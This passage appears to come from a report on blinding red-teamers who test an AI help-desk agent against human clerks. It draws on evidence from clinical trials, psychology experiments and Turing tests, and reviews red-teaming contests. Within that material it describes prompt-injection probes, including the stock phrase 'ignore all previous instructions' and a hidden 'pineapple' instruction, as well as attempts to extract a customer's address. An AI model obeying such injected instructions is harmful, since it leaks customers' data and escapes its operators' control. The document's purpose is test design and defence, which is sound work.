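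Suspicion may also outlast the test that caused it. Nobody received a warning on the second day of the Tularosa study, yet one participant who had received a false warning on the first day still doubted whether the machines were legitimate and decided to concentrate on finding any that were. This is a single case, but red teamers who attack several targets in a row could behave the same way. If the company tells them before the first chat that they may be facing an AI, they may still be checking for one in the fifth, whatever the company has told them by then.

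## What do clinical trials and psychology experiments show about blinding?

Blinding has been an established precaution in clinical trials since around 1950. Many trials are still not blinded, so medical researchers have been able to measure how much blinding matters. How their results apply to the help desk depends on which person in a trial a red teamer resembles.

### The red teamer's two roles

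In a drug trial, a doctor gives the treatment and looks after the patient, and an outcome assessor decides whether the patient has improved. A doctor who knows which patients are getting the new drug may give them more attention or extra medicines. Researchers call the resulting distortion performance bias. An assessor who knows this may read an unclear X-ray from one of those patients more favorably, which is called detection bias or observer bias.

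A red teamer is like the doctor, because knowing the target can change what they try and how long they persist. A red teamer who also reports whether an attack succeeded, as the Tularosa participants did, is like the assessor too. For example, a red teamer who is sure that AI agents leak information may count the reply "Yes, it's going to your place by the station" as a success against an agent, but press a human clerk for the street name before counting a success.

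*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026), a survey carried out inside two trials of a procedure on the lining of the womb, defines performance bias as a change in behaviour that would not occur in real-world use. By that definition, choosing attacks that suit the target is not bias, but going easy on a human clerk is bias if a real thief would not do so. Blinding the attacker removes both changes, while blinding the judge removes only bias, because a real theft has no judge whose knowledge the test needs to imitate.

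### Two neurologists for each patient

The best-known demonstration of observer bias comes from a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994) describes three groups of patients. The first received cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, through a drip. The second took it as tablets and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. Both groups also took the steroid prednisone. The third group had sham plasma exchange and placebo medicines. At every assessment, two neurologists examined the patient, one who knew which treatment the patient was receiving and one who did not.

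Neither treatment was better than placebo when blinded neurologists scored the patients, but the plasma exchange group did better at 6, 12 and 24 months when unblinded neurologists scored them. Both groups of neurologists scored the same patients, so a real treatment effect cannot explain why only the unblinded scores showed a benefit. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding had prevented them from declaring an ineffective treatment effective.

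The unblinded neurologists also knew who was getting intravenous cyclophosphamide, but their scores showed no benefit from it, so knowing the treatment was apparently not enough to bias them. Perhaps they hoped for more from plasma exchange, though the trial did not measure this. If so, letting a judge at the help desk know which transcripts came from an AI agent may do little harm when the judge has no opinion about AI agents.

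The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that it was inconsistent across time points and may be atypical. In their analysis of the trial, reclassifying two of 140 patients removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. The difference may be this small partly because they combined the treatment groups of any trial that had several, which would dilute a bias affecting only one group. Still, a single trial cannot establish how large observer bias usually is.

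### Trials with both kinds of assessor

Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for every trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They found 21 with usable results, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how badly angina limited a patient.

They compared odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A lower ratio means a more effective treatment. Suppose a blinded assessor finds that 20 of 100 treated wounds and 33 of 100 untreated wounds have not healed. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (33/67), or about 0.51. If an unblinded assessor decides that six of those 20 treated wounds have healed, the ratio falls to 0.33,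 so changing six verdicts out of 200 makes the treatment look much more effective.

The real trials followed much the same pattern. Unblinded assessors produced odds ratios that were 36% lower on average than blinded assessors did, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 4% to 57%. But in a typical trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically disagreed about 22% of patients, but most of these disagreements cancelled out, and the bias came from the few that did not.

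Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Similarly, a judge at the help desk who wants the company to look secure might overlook leaks by both the clerk and the agent. Overlooking more of one target's leaks than the other's would distort the comparison.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), by the same group, covers outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles or of Parkinson's disease. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors saw an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores are spread). Unblinded assessors saw a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger, an exaggeration of about 68%, though the confidence interval is very wide, from 14% to 230%.

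The largest difference came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. Blinded investigators saw a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations over the older treatment, while the investigators who had given the injections saw a benefit of 1.57. Raters using the same scale had agreed well in the past, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against treating such agreement as protection against bias, because raters who hope for the same result can agree and still all be wrong. Similarly, two judges at the help desk who both distrust AI would not correct each other.

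But the blinded investigators in the wrinkle trial looked at photographs, while the others looked at the patient's face, so some of the difference may come from what each could see. In the six trials where both assessors used the same kind of procedure, the average difference was 0.09 standard deviations, which is consistent with zero, compared with 0.30 in the other ten. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not conclude that the procedure explained the bias, and six trials are too few to settle it, but the figure of 68% may be too high. A red teamer who took part in a chat and a judge who reads the transcript afterwards also have different information, so a disagreement between them would not prove that the red teamer was biased.

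Later reviews mostly support the existence of the bias but suggest it is smaller. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all, and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 14% (interval 8% to 19%). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar bias, of 27%, for outcomes that measure how long something takes to happen. This would matter to testers who time how long a target holds out before giving away the address.

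### Recent evidence from cancer trials

Cancer drug trials often measure how long patients live without their cancer getting worse. The hospital's own doctors may judge this from scans, or a central panel may do so without knowing who received which drug. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 large trials with such an outcome. In 45 of them, a blinded panel served as a check on the main analysis. The panel's conclusion agreed with the main one in 35 trials, disagreed in one, and was not clearly reported in the other nine.

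This is weaker evidence than it seems that blinding the assessor hardly matters, because in 33 of the study's 45 trials, the patients and their doctors also did not know who was receiving which drug. The panel was therefore mostly checking one blinded assessment against another. The two assessments could also agree on whether a drug works but disagree about how well it works.

Brown and colleagues also found that trials using a blinded panel for the main analysis were more likely to succeed, whereas blinding should make success less likely if it removes errors that favor the treatment. They suggest that these trials may have been better designed or had different sponsors. Such differences make it hard to learn about blinding by comparing one trial with another.

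### MetaBLIND

The largest careful attempt at that comparison is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It used data from 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined trials that asked the same medical question. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the trials that had blinded a particular group of people with those that had not, then averaged the differences across all the meta-analyses.

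Their results are ratios of odds ratios. A value of 1 means blinded and unblinded trials agreed on average, and a value below 1 means unblinded trials reported larger benefits.

| Who was blinded in some trials but not others | How the trials measured the outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 0.98 (0.69–1.39) |
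| Doctors and nurses | Their own decisions, such as readmitting a patient | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) |
| Doctors and nurses | Blinded observers or patients | 0.97 (0.64–1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | Their own subjective judgments | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

The fourth row is the closest to a help-desk test with blinded judges, because only the people delivering the treatment might know what it is. Any difference should come from what they did, since the people measuring the result did not know which treatment was given. The estimate is close to 1, but the interval runs from a 36% exaggeration of the benefit to a 45% bias in the other direction, so the result is not evidence that what the person acting knows makes no difference.

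Moustgaard and colleagues had not expected these results. Hróbjartsson, who led the two reviews of observer bias, also helped plan MetaBLIND. The team concluded that blinding might matter less than most researchers believe, or that their method might be unable to detect its effect, and advised trial designers to keep blinding where they can.

### How the two kinds of study can disagree

When two assessors judge the same patients, the treatment is also the same, but the blinded and unblinded trials in MetaBLIND could differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues say that trials designed to resemble everyday practice may be less likely to use blinding, and may also find smaller benefits because they admit a wider range of patients and supervise them less closely.

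Such a difference could hide a real bias. Suppose a treatment's odds ratio is 0.80 in tightly run, blinded trials and would be 0.90 in everyday practice. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 11%, the everyday trials will report an odds ratio of 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80. The two sets of trials then give the same result, even though the assessors in the everyday trials are biased.

MetaBLIND could also include a medical question only if some trials of it had used blinding and others had not, so it left out questions where researchers think blinding is so important that everyone uses it. Some trials were probably described as blinded even though the assessors could tell who had received what. Counting these trials as blinded would make the blinded and unblinded groups look more alike than they should. Statisticians have several indices for measuring this kind of failure.

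Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, the individual ratios ran from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared a new tablet with the same drug given through a drip, the unblinded assessors seem to have favoured the drip. Other assessors may overcorrect in trying to be fair. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) notes that observer bias often favours the treatment under test, which makes sense if the people running a trial hope the treatment works. The direction is much harder to guess at the help desk, because a judge who works for the AI agent's developer may excuse the agent's leaks, while one who fears for the clerks' jobs may excuse the clerks' leaks.

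Few trials use two assessors, and those that do may not be typical, perhaps because the organisers already suspected a problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct the results of other trials.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The lower end of MetaBLIND's interval for outcome assessors is 0.86, the same figure Pitre and colleagues obtained from trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors. A bias of around 10% would fit both kinds of study fairly well. MetaBLIND is, however, evidence against the idea that unblinded assessors routinely exaggerate benefits by a third or more.

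### The experiment nobody has run on doctors

Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor's ratings of the same patients can reveal biased judging, but not biased treatment. If a doctor gives extra care to patients on the new drug and they get better because of it, a blinded assessor will correctly report the improvement. To detect biased treatment, researchers would have to decide at random which doctors know what treatment their patients are getting, then have blinded assessors measure the results.

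Pitre and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found none that compared blinded and unblinded healthcare providers, such as doctors, within the same trial, so they had to rely on comparisons between whole trials. These suggested that trials exaggerated odds ratios by 18% when assessors were unblinded, 15% when patients were and 8% when healthcare providers were. The 8% could easily be due to chance, and most of the underlying studies had a high risk of confounding. The evidence is therefore better for blinding assessors than for blinding doctors, but nobody has shown that bias in doctors matters less.

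Some trials have randomised whether patients are blinded. Moustgaard and colleagues mention a review of 12 such trials, mostly of treatments such as acupuncture, in which some patients knew only that they might receive a placebo, while others knew exactly which treatment they were getting.

In trials where patients reported their own symptoms, unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. This effect is large, but because it relies on self-reports, it combines changes in how patients behaved with changes in how they judged their symptoms.

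*Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who know they are in the control group drop out more often than those who know they are getting the new treatment, and that this pattern is uncommon in well-blinded trials. Red teamers who had looked forward to attacking an AI might similarly lose interest if they find out they have been given the clerk.

A red teamer may also have more room for bias than a doctor. Pitre and colleagues argue that performance bias is unlikely if doctors have no other effective treatment to offer, or if a strict protocol governs everything they do. In a trial of a pill, most of the effect comes from the pill, whatever the doctor believes. A red teamer, however, invents the attack, words it and decides when to stop. The medical figures for doctors may therefore be too low for free-form attacks. They are probably a better guide to tests in which every attacker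 sends the same prepared messages.

### Rats labelled bright and dull

Psychologists have tested more directly how people's expectations affect their own actions. In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode reported an experiment in which students trained rats to run a maze. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and told others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats were actually ordinary laboratory animals, assigned to the two groups arbitrarily, yet the supposedly good ones did better.

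The rats could not have known what the students expected, so the students must have differed in how they treated the rats or recorded their performance. The experiment resembles an open red-teaming test in which the organisers lie about the target. Two equally robust help-desk agents might get different scores if the company told its red teamers that one was easy to break and the other was hard to break.

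Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of such expectancy effects in 1978, with subjects including animals, laboratory volunteers and schoolchildren. They concluded that the effects were real, though their size varied greatly with the kind of task.

Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver had already challenged much of the earlier evidence in 1968. They argued that many of the experiments did not clearly show an effect, often because of how the researchers had analysed the data. Where results did follow expectations, they thought that experimenters might have misjudged or misrecorded what they saw without influencing the subjects. This distinction matters for the help desk because an independent judge can correct a red teamer's wrong records but cannot make up for a half-hearted attack.

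Research on teachers raises another difficulty. Rosenthal famously claimed that pupils improve when their teachers expect them to. A 2005 review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that such self-fulfilling expectations do occur in classrooms, but that their effects are usually small. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because teachers are good at judging who will do well.

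Red teamers' expectations may also be accurate. If experienced attackers expect the AI agent to be the weaker target and then get the address from it more often, the agent may really be weaker, or they may have tried harder against it. An ordinary open test can't separate these explanations. Rosenthal and Fode could rule out the first because their labels were unrelated to the rats' actual ability.

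### A stopwatch and an infrared beam

An experiment in Brussels separated what experimenters did from what they recorded. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat a famous American study from 1996. In that study, an assistant with a stopwatch timed students as they walked away down a corridor. Students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly than the others, a kind of influence psychologists call priming.

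Doyen and colleagues first tested 120 students. Infrared sensors hidden in the corridor timed their walking, and the experimenters did not know which students had seen the words about old age. Students who had seen the words did not walk more slowly. They took 6.27 seconds on average, and the others took 6.39.

They then tested 50 more students with ten new experimenters. They told half the experimenters that primed students would walk more slowly, and the other half that primed students would walk faster. To make this convincing, they briefed each experimenter for an hour and had an actor pose as the first student and behave as predicted. The experimenters knew which students were primed and timed everyone with a stopwatch. Infrared sensors were also running, but the experimenters believed the sensors were unreliable.

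The table shows how much longer the primed students took than the others. A negative figure means the primed students were faster. The last column is the stopwatch figure minus the infrared figure. This difference is the part of the result that came from timing errors.

| Experimenters expected primed students to be | By stopwatch | By infrared sensor | From timing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.52 s | 0.43 s | 0.09 s |
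| Faster | −0.63 s | 0.06 s | −0.69 s |

Both groups of experimenters found what they expected when they timed the students with a stopwatch. Sensor readings showed that the primed students really did walk more slowly when experimenters expected slowness, and errors in timing added little. The primed students walked no faster than the others when experimenters expected speed, so the whole effect in that group came from errors in stopwatch timing.

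A red teamer who expects the AI agent to be weak could be affected in the same two ways. They may attack it with more conviction and actually get the address more often, or they may attack both targets equally well but be more willing to count a vague reply from the agent as a leak. Replacing the stopwatch with the sensors removed the false result in the bottom row, but not the real change in behaviour in the top row. Similarly, a blinded judge would correct the generous scoring but not the extra conviction.

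The experiment is too small to show how large either effect usually is. Although 50 students took part, the test of expectations compares only five experimenters with five others. Even the students who had not been primed walked about half a second faster with the experimenters who expected speed. Those experimenters may have acted more briskly with everyone because of what they had heard, or they may have been brisker people. Doyen and colleagues found no sign that students tested by the same experimenter resembled one another, but with only five students per experimenter, they could easily have missed a resemblance. They also did not record what the experimenters did differently, so how the expectation reached the students is unknown.

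The experimenters also held unusually strong beliefs, which they had just acquired from people they trusted. Professional red teamers would bring their own beliefs about AI, which might be weaker or might be based on years of breaking chatbots.

### Judging leaks and making attacks

For the company, blinding the judges is the easier decision. Hróbjartsson and colleagues write that blinded assessment takes little effort compared with running a trial and is possible in most trials. It doesn't make the help-desk test less realistic, and when leaks are rare, a few biased verdicts can badly distort the comparison. Suppose the agent and the clerk each leak the address in 10 of 100 chats. A judge who distrusts AI counts three harmless replies from the agent as leaks and excuses three real leaks by the clerk. The judge is right about 194 of the 200 chats, but the count is now 13 to 7, so the agent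 appears to leak almost twice as often as the clerk.

A bias like this can affect only borderline cases. If the company invents a unique address for each test, software can search the transcripts for it, and nobody's opinion of AI will affect the count. Hints such as "by the station" still require judgment, so the company should decide how to count them before anyone reads the chats.

The evidence that subjective outcomes are the most exposed to observer bias is only suggestive, although the idea seems obvious. In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 45% when the outcome was clearly subjective and by 7% when it was moderately so. The trials that used scales showed a similar pattern. The link with subjectivity was not statistically significant in either case, and MetaBLIND found no sign of it. None of the trials with both blinded and unblinded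 assessors had a fully objective outcome, such as death, so they could not compare clearly subjective outcomes with fully objective ones. The argument for using an invented address rests more on common sense than on these figures.

Blinding the attackers is harder to justify from the medical evidence, because nobody has directly measured how blinding affects doctors. It can also take away knowledge that a real thief would have. But blinding the judges cannot correct for attackers who try less hard against the clerk, because if nobody asks for the address, the transcript contains no leak for the judges to find.

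## How is red teaming blinded today, and can attackers work out what they face?

Organisers of AI red-teaming exercises often hide the model's name from attackers but tell them that the target is an AI. A company that wants to hide whether an AI agent or a clerk is answering can use some of the same methods, but this is harder to hide than a model's name.

### Hiding the model's name

In an early example, the AI developer Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The assistant ran on one of twelve systems, which differed in size and safety measures. Anthropic assigned the systems at random and did not tell workers which one they had. Random assignment mattered because about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. If those 50 had chosen their own targets,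 the system they favoured would have looked weak simply because they were attacking it.

The workers also rated their own success after each conversation, from 0 to 4. Because they weren't told which system they were attacking, it was harder for them to give themselves a higher score just because they had heard that system was unsafe. They could still notice differences in style, though. The systems that were hardest to break, which picked the least harmful of sixteen candidate replies, tended to be evasive.

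Contests with prize money need more protection, because participants usually choose their targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on anonymised agents running 22 models. Some models were unreleased, so anonymity may have protected the developers as well as the results. Software judged the submissions, and experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes settled appeals, so the attackers did not make the final decisions. Even with anonymity, joining late may have inflated the success rate against OpenAI's o3, perhaps because participants had already had weeks to perfect their attacks.

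In the later contest with 13 models, which CAISI also described, every participant saw a different set of invented names. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this was to reduce selection bias. The interface listed the models alphabetically by invented name and selected the top one by default, so each person's default target was effectively random. If everyone had seen the same names, a forum post saying that "Falcon" was easy to break could have led all the participants to target that model.

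The 464 participants in that contest could switch targets whenever they liked, yet attackers were spread fairly evenly, with most models having between 130 and 160 different attackers. The effort spent on each model still varied, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding the models' names makes it less likely that reputation explains this gap, but it doesn't guarantee that both models faced equally good attacks.

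Hiding the models' names also kept their reputations from influencing which responses participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit it. They submitted about 68,000 of some 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Someone who knew that a model had a reputation for being unbreakable might not have submitted a borderline response from it.

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI used another method, in which red teamers compared replies from two anonymised models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its safety tests, describes 25 red teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement who tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw replies from the new gpt-5-thinking and the older o3 in parallel, and rated the new model's replies as safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

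Showing the replies in parallel prevents red teamers from spending longer on one model than on the other. It also limits how well they can adapt, since a follow-up that suits one model's reply may make little sense as an answer to the other's. OpenAI attributes the result to how much detail each model gave and to the new model's training, which taught it to give a safe partial answer where older models would refuse outright. Red teamers could see these differences, so one who had used o3 before might have recognised it. The interval may also be too narrow, since it is about as wide as 4,500 independent ratings would produce, but the ratings came from only 25 people, each with their own tastes.

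Such blinding is not universal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes 1,500 hours of red teaming by two outside firms. It gives the kinds of harm they tested, but not whether the testers knew which version of the model they had. This could matter because the firms tested several versions during development, and the company used the failures of earlier versions to train later ones. A tester who knows that a version is supposed to be fixed may think an attack on it is less likely to work.

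All these exercises hide which AI the red teamers are attacking. That is easier than hiding an AI among people, because the models reply at similar speeds and in similar styles, and none of them has to pass as human.

### Can people tell an AI from a human?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to pick the human. Red teamers face a similar task when a company doesn't tell them whether the help desk they are testing is a human or an AI, but they also have to carry out their attack.

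In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes. They added fifteen-minute chats in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Some of the AI systems had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table includes ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot used to check that the judges were paying attention.

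| AI system | Persona | Length of chat | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

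Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which is more than enough to pass the Turing test but would be a problem in a blinded red-teaming test. It means that the judges could tell the AI and the human apart but mistook one for the other. Red teamers who made the same mistake would tell sad stories to the AI agent and try prompt injection on the human clerk. The best figure for blinding is 50%, and LLaMa with a persona came closer to it than GPT-4.5 did.

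The persona made a large difference. Even the language models without a persona had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and background on the experiment. An ordinary help-desk agent has no such instructions and may admit to being an AI. In 19% of the five-minute games, judges asked directly whether they were talking to a human.

In a newer test, conducted in Finnish, judges also did no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly because colloquial Finnish differs greatly from the written language. After asking roughly five questions each, 17 of the 36 judges correctly picked the human, 16 picked the AI and 3 were undecided. The experimenters had told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. The sample is small, but colloquial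 language clearly misled the judges. They took it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two.

People who aren't looking for an AI do no better. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into small text-chat teams, some of which secretly included AI agents. When asked afterwards, participants judged 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates to be AI. Those who knew more about AI were no better at telling them apart.

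Other results are further from chance. In the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished AI participants from humans with 72% accuracy. Speech and video are harder to disguise than text. When *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) asked people how long they had needed to realise that a talking video agent was an AI, 80.5% answered ten seconds or less. The wording of the question revealed that the agent was an AI, so some may have exaggerated how quickly they noticed, but a company with a telephone or video help desk should still expect blinding to be harder than it is over text chat.

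People's initial assumptions also depend on the setting. In the chat teams, most judgments were "human", whether the teammate was a person or an AI. In *AI or Human?* (2025), people talked to a robot controlled by either an AI or a hidden person. They were right in 71 of 136 trials, about the same as chance, but in 50 of the 65 trials they got wrong, they mistook a person for an AI. People may also lean towards assuming that a chat window on a company website is an AI, especially if their job is to break chatbots.

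### Questions that work

Judges in the English-language tests mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning. Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate judges wrote something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard jailbreak, such as telling the other side to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

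The Finnish judges showed a similar pattern. They were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, and did best when they relied on their knowledge of how language models work, although that advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

Many red teamers try jailbreaks as a normal part of their work, which makes them harder to blind. Even if a prompt injection fails, the reply gives the attacker some evidence about whether the target is a human or an AI. A human clerk will probably ask what the message means, while an AI agent may decline to change its instructions.

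Red teamers have other advantages over the judges in these experiments. They may have a whole afternoon, they can compare several chats, and they could use software. Yan and colleagues found that a computer could use reliable differences in the conversations to classify teammates as AI or human very accurately, even though people could not. An attacker with transcripts from known AI agents and known clerks could train a similar program.

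Red teamers might also do no better than other people. In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, and neither were those who often used chatbots. A help desk also gives an attacker fewer clues than a free conversation, because clerks often paste in prepared replies that make them sound like machines. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback. Until someone does this, nobody will know how quickly a professional would recognise an AI help-desk agent.

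### How players found AlphaStar

StarCraft players who were not told when they were facing AlphaStar did not recognise it from play alone. According to Scientific American, some of them noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In recordings of those games, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human. All three accounts belonged to AlphaStar, and DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly and using other tricks to keep it hidden.

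So the first clue was in the records around the games, and players found it by comparing notes. The help-desk company could make the same kind of mistake. Red teamers could tell the AI agent from the clerks without reading the replies if the agent's chats always open within a second and the clerks' chats pause for lunch, if the agent's test account has a lower number than the clerks' accounts, or if the "clerk" called Sam never goes off shift. Keeping red teamers from discussing the test with one another would help, because a pattern that is obvious across fifty chats may not show up in two.

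Clues that a real thief would never have, such as an account number that exists only in the test, are worth removing because they make the test less realistic. A style of reply that any customer could recognise is worth keeping, because it is part of the real system and a thief would benefit from it too. Removing it would make the attacks on the AI system and the human more alike, but less like a real thief's.

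### What it costs to hide the giveaways

Speed is the obvious giveaway. In the chat teams, people were more likely to take a fast replier for an AI. Jones and Bergen delayed their AI systems' messages in proportion to the length of the incoming message and of the reply, and a company could do the same. But if the red teamers have a fixed amount of time, a delay also protects the agent by limiting how many attempts they can make. Suppose an attacker takes 30 seconds to write a message, the agent replies in 5 seconds and the clerk in 60, and one attempt takes ten messages. In three hours the attacker can make 30 attempts on the agent and 12 on the clerk. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, slowing the agent to the clerk's speed lowers the success rate against it from 79% to 46%, although its replies are no safer. Giving red teamers a fixed number of attempts avoids this, but the test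 then leaves out the extra attempts a thief could make because the real agent replies quickly.

Style is harder to hide. A persona can make an AI agent sound human, but then the company isn't testing the agent it plans to use. In the Finnish experiment, the model wrote its own persona instructions, which included "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful" and allowed it to forget details, answer evasively and change its mind. An evasive agent might protect the customer's address better than the real one would, while a forgetful agent might skip the identity check. In the tests of email agents described earlier, an agent's instructions could make it fail almost every time, so a persona may also affect robustness.

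Personas also change how an AI behaves in ordinary conversation. In the online group discussions in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 68% of a generic AI's contributions contained questions, compared with 54% for an AI with a persona. People replied to 31% of the generic AI's contributions and 24% of those from the AI with a persona. An agent with a persona may therefore ask fewer of the questions that expose a fraud.

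The company could disguise the clerk instead, by having both targets use the same approved phrases wherever possible. This changes little if its clerks already work from a script. Otherwise, the test no longer measures how they normally work. A clerk who must choose from a list of replies can't say, for example, "that's odd, you told me a different postcode a minute ago".

Another option is a relay, a person or program that passes every message between the red teamer and the target in the same style. A human relay who retypes the agent's replies may correct its mistakes, or notice an address in a reply and hesitate to pass it on. A program that rewrites the replies could remove a hint that would have counted as a leak. If it also rewrites the attacker's messages, it may damage a prompt injection that depends on exact wording or hidden characters. The relay then acts as an extra defence that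 customers' real chats won't have. To measure the relay's effect, the company could run some open tests with it and some without.

Errors and gaps in knowledge can also reveal whether a target is an AI or a human. Judges in the Turing tests were often right when they judged someone to be human because they didn't know something. An attacker could slip an obscure question into a chat about a parcel and see whether the answer is suspiciously good. The company can prevent this by restricting its agent to questions about orders and accounts. If it already plans to do that in the real service, the test requires no extra change to the agent.

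The company can give both targets the same wording for refusals, so that the wording doesn't reveal which is the AI. It can also give them the same answer to "Are you a human?", although in some places the law requires a company to disclose an AI. But shared wording can't hide an agent that obeys a hidden instruction. If a red teamer tells the target to end every message with the word "pineapple" and it does, the red teamer has both identified an AI and found a weakness. The company could hide this only by removing the weakness, which is the kind the test is meant to find.

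Red teamers may spend effort looking for whatever the company hides. The earlier example of attackers who used three of their ten attempts to identify the target assumed that their questions always worked. The Turing tests suggest that many popular questions don't. A red teamer could ask about the weather, the target's weekend and their favourite food, and still not know whether the target is human. Some of that effort would still be useful, because small talk can also win a clerk's trust. Prompt injection can both reveal that the target is an AI agent and attack it, so attackers who know which probes work will lose less effort to blinding than those who don't.

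### Measuring how blind the attackers were

Since no disguise is perfect, the company should measure how well its disguise worked. One way is to ask red teamers what they think they faced, with "don't know" as an option, and calculate an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2004. The index is calculated separately for each target. It equals the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong guesses, divided by the number of people who answered, including those who said "don't know".

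Suppose 40 attackers face the AI agent, and 26 guess AI, 8 guess human and 6 do not know. The index is (26 − 8)/40 = 0.45. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 if everyone guessed wrong. With only 40 attackers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.70.

Attackers may have reached an index of 0.45 by assuming that every chat window is an AI, rather than by recognising the agent, so the company also needs the index for the clerk. The table adds hypothetical guesses from 40 attackers who faced the clerk, and the actual guesses from the chat-team experiment.

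| Who or what they faced | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Didn't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent (invented) | 26 | 8 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Clerk (invented) | 22 | 12 | 6 | −0.25 |
| AI teammate (Yan and colleagues) | 217 | 358 | 110 | −0.21 |
| Human teammate (Yan and colleagues) | 245 | 495 | 147 | 0.28 |

In the invented test, 22 of the 40 attackers facing the clerk also guessed AI, so most of the 0.45 reflects a general belief that the target was an AI. The sum of the two indices roughly measures how much the guesses depended on the target's true identity, because it is zero when people guess the same way about both targets. Its maximum is 2. The sum is 0.20 in the invented test and about 0.08 in the chat teams, where most people instead assumed that their teammates were human.

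Beliefs may have affected the attacks even if the sum is near zero. If nearly all the red teamers thought they were attacking an AI, for example, they would have attacked both targets the same way, treating the clerk as a machine.

The Finnish study measured its judges' accuracy with a ratio of the same form, but counted anyone who chose the lowest confidence rating as undecided. Red teamers could rate their confidence too, which would separate those who knew what they were attacking from those who guessed because they had to answer.

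### When to ask

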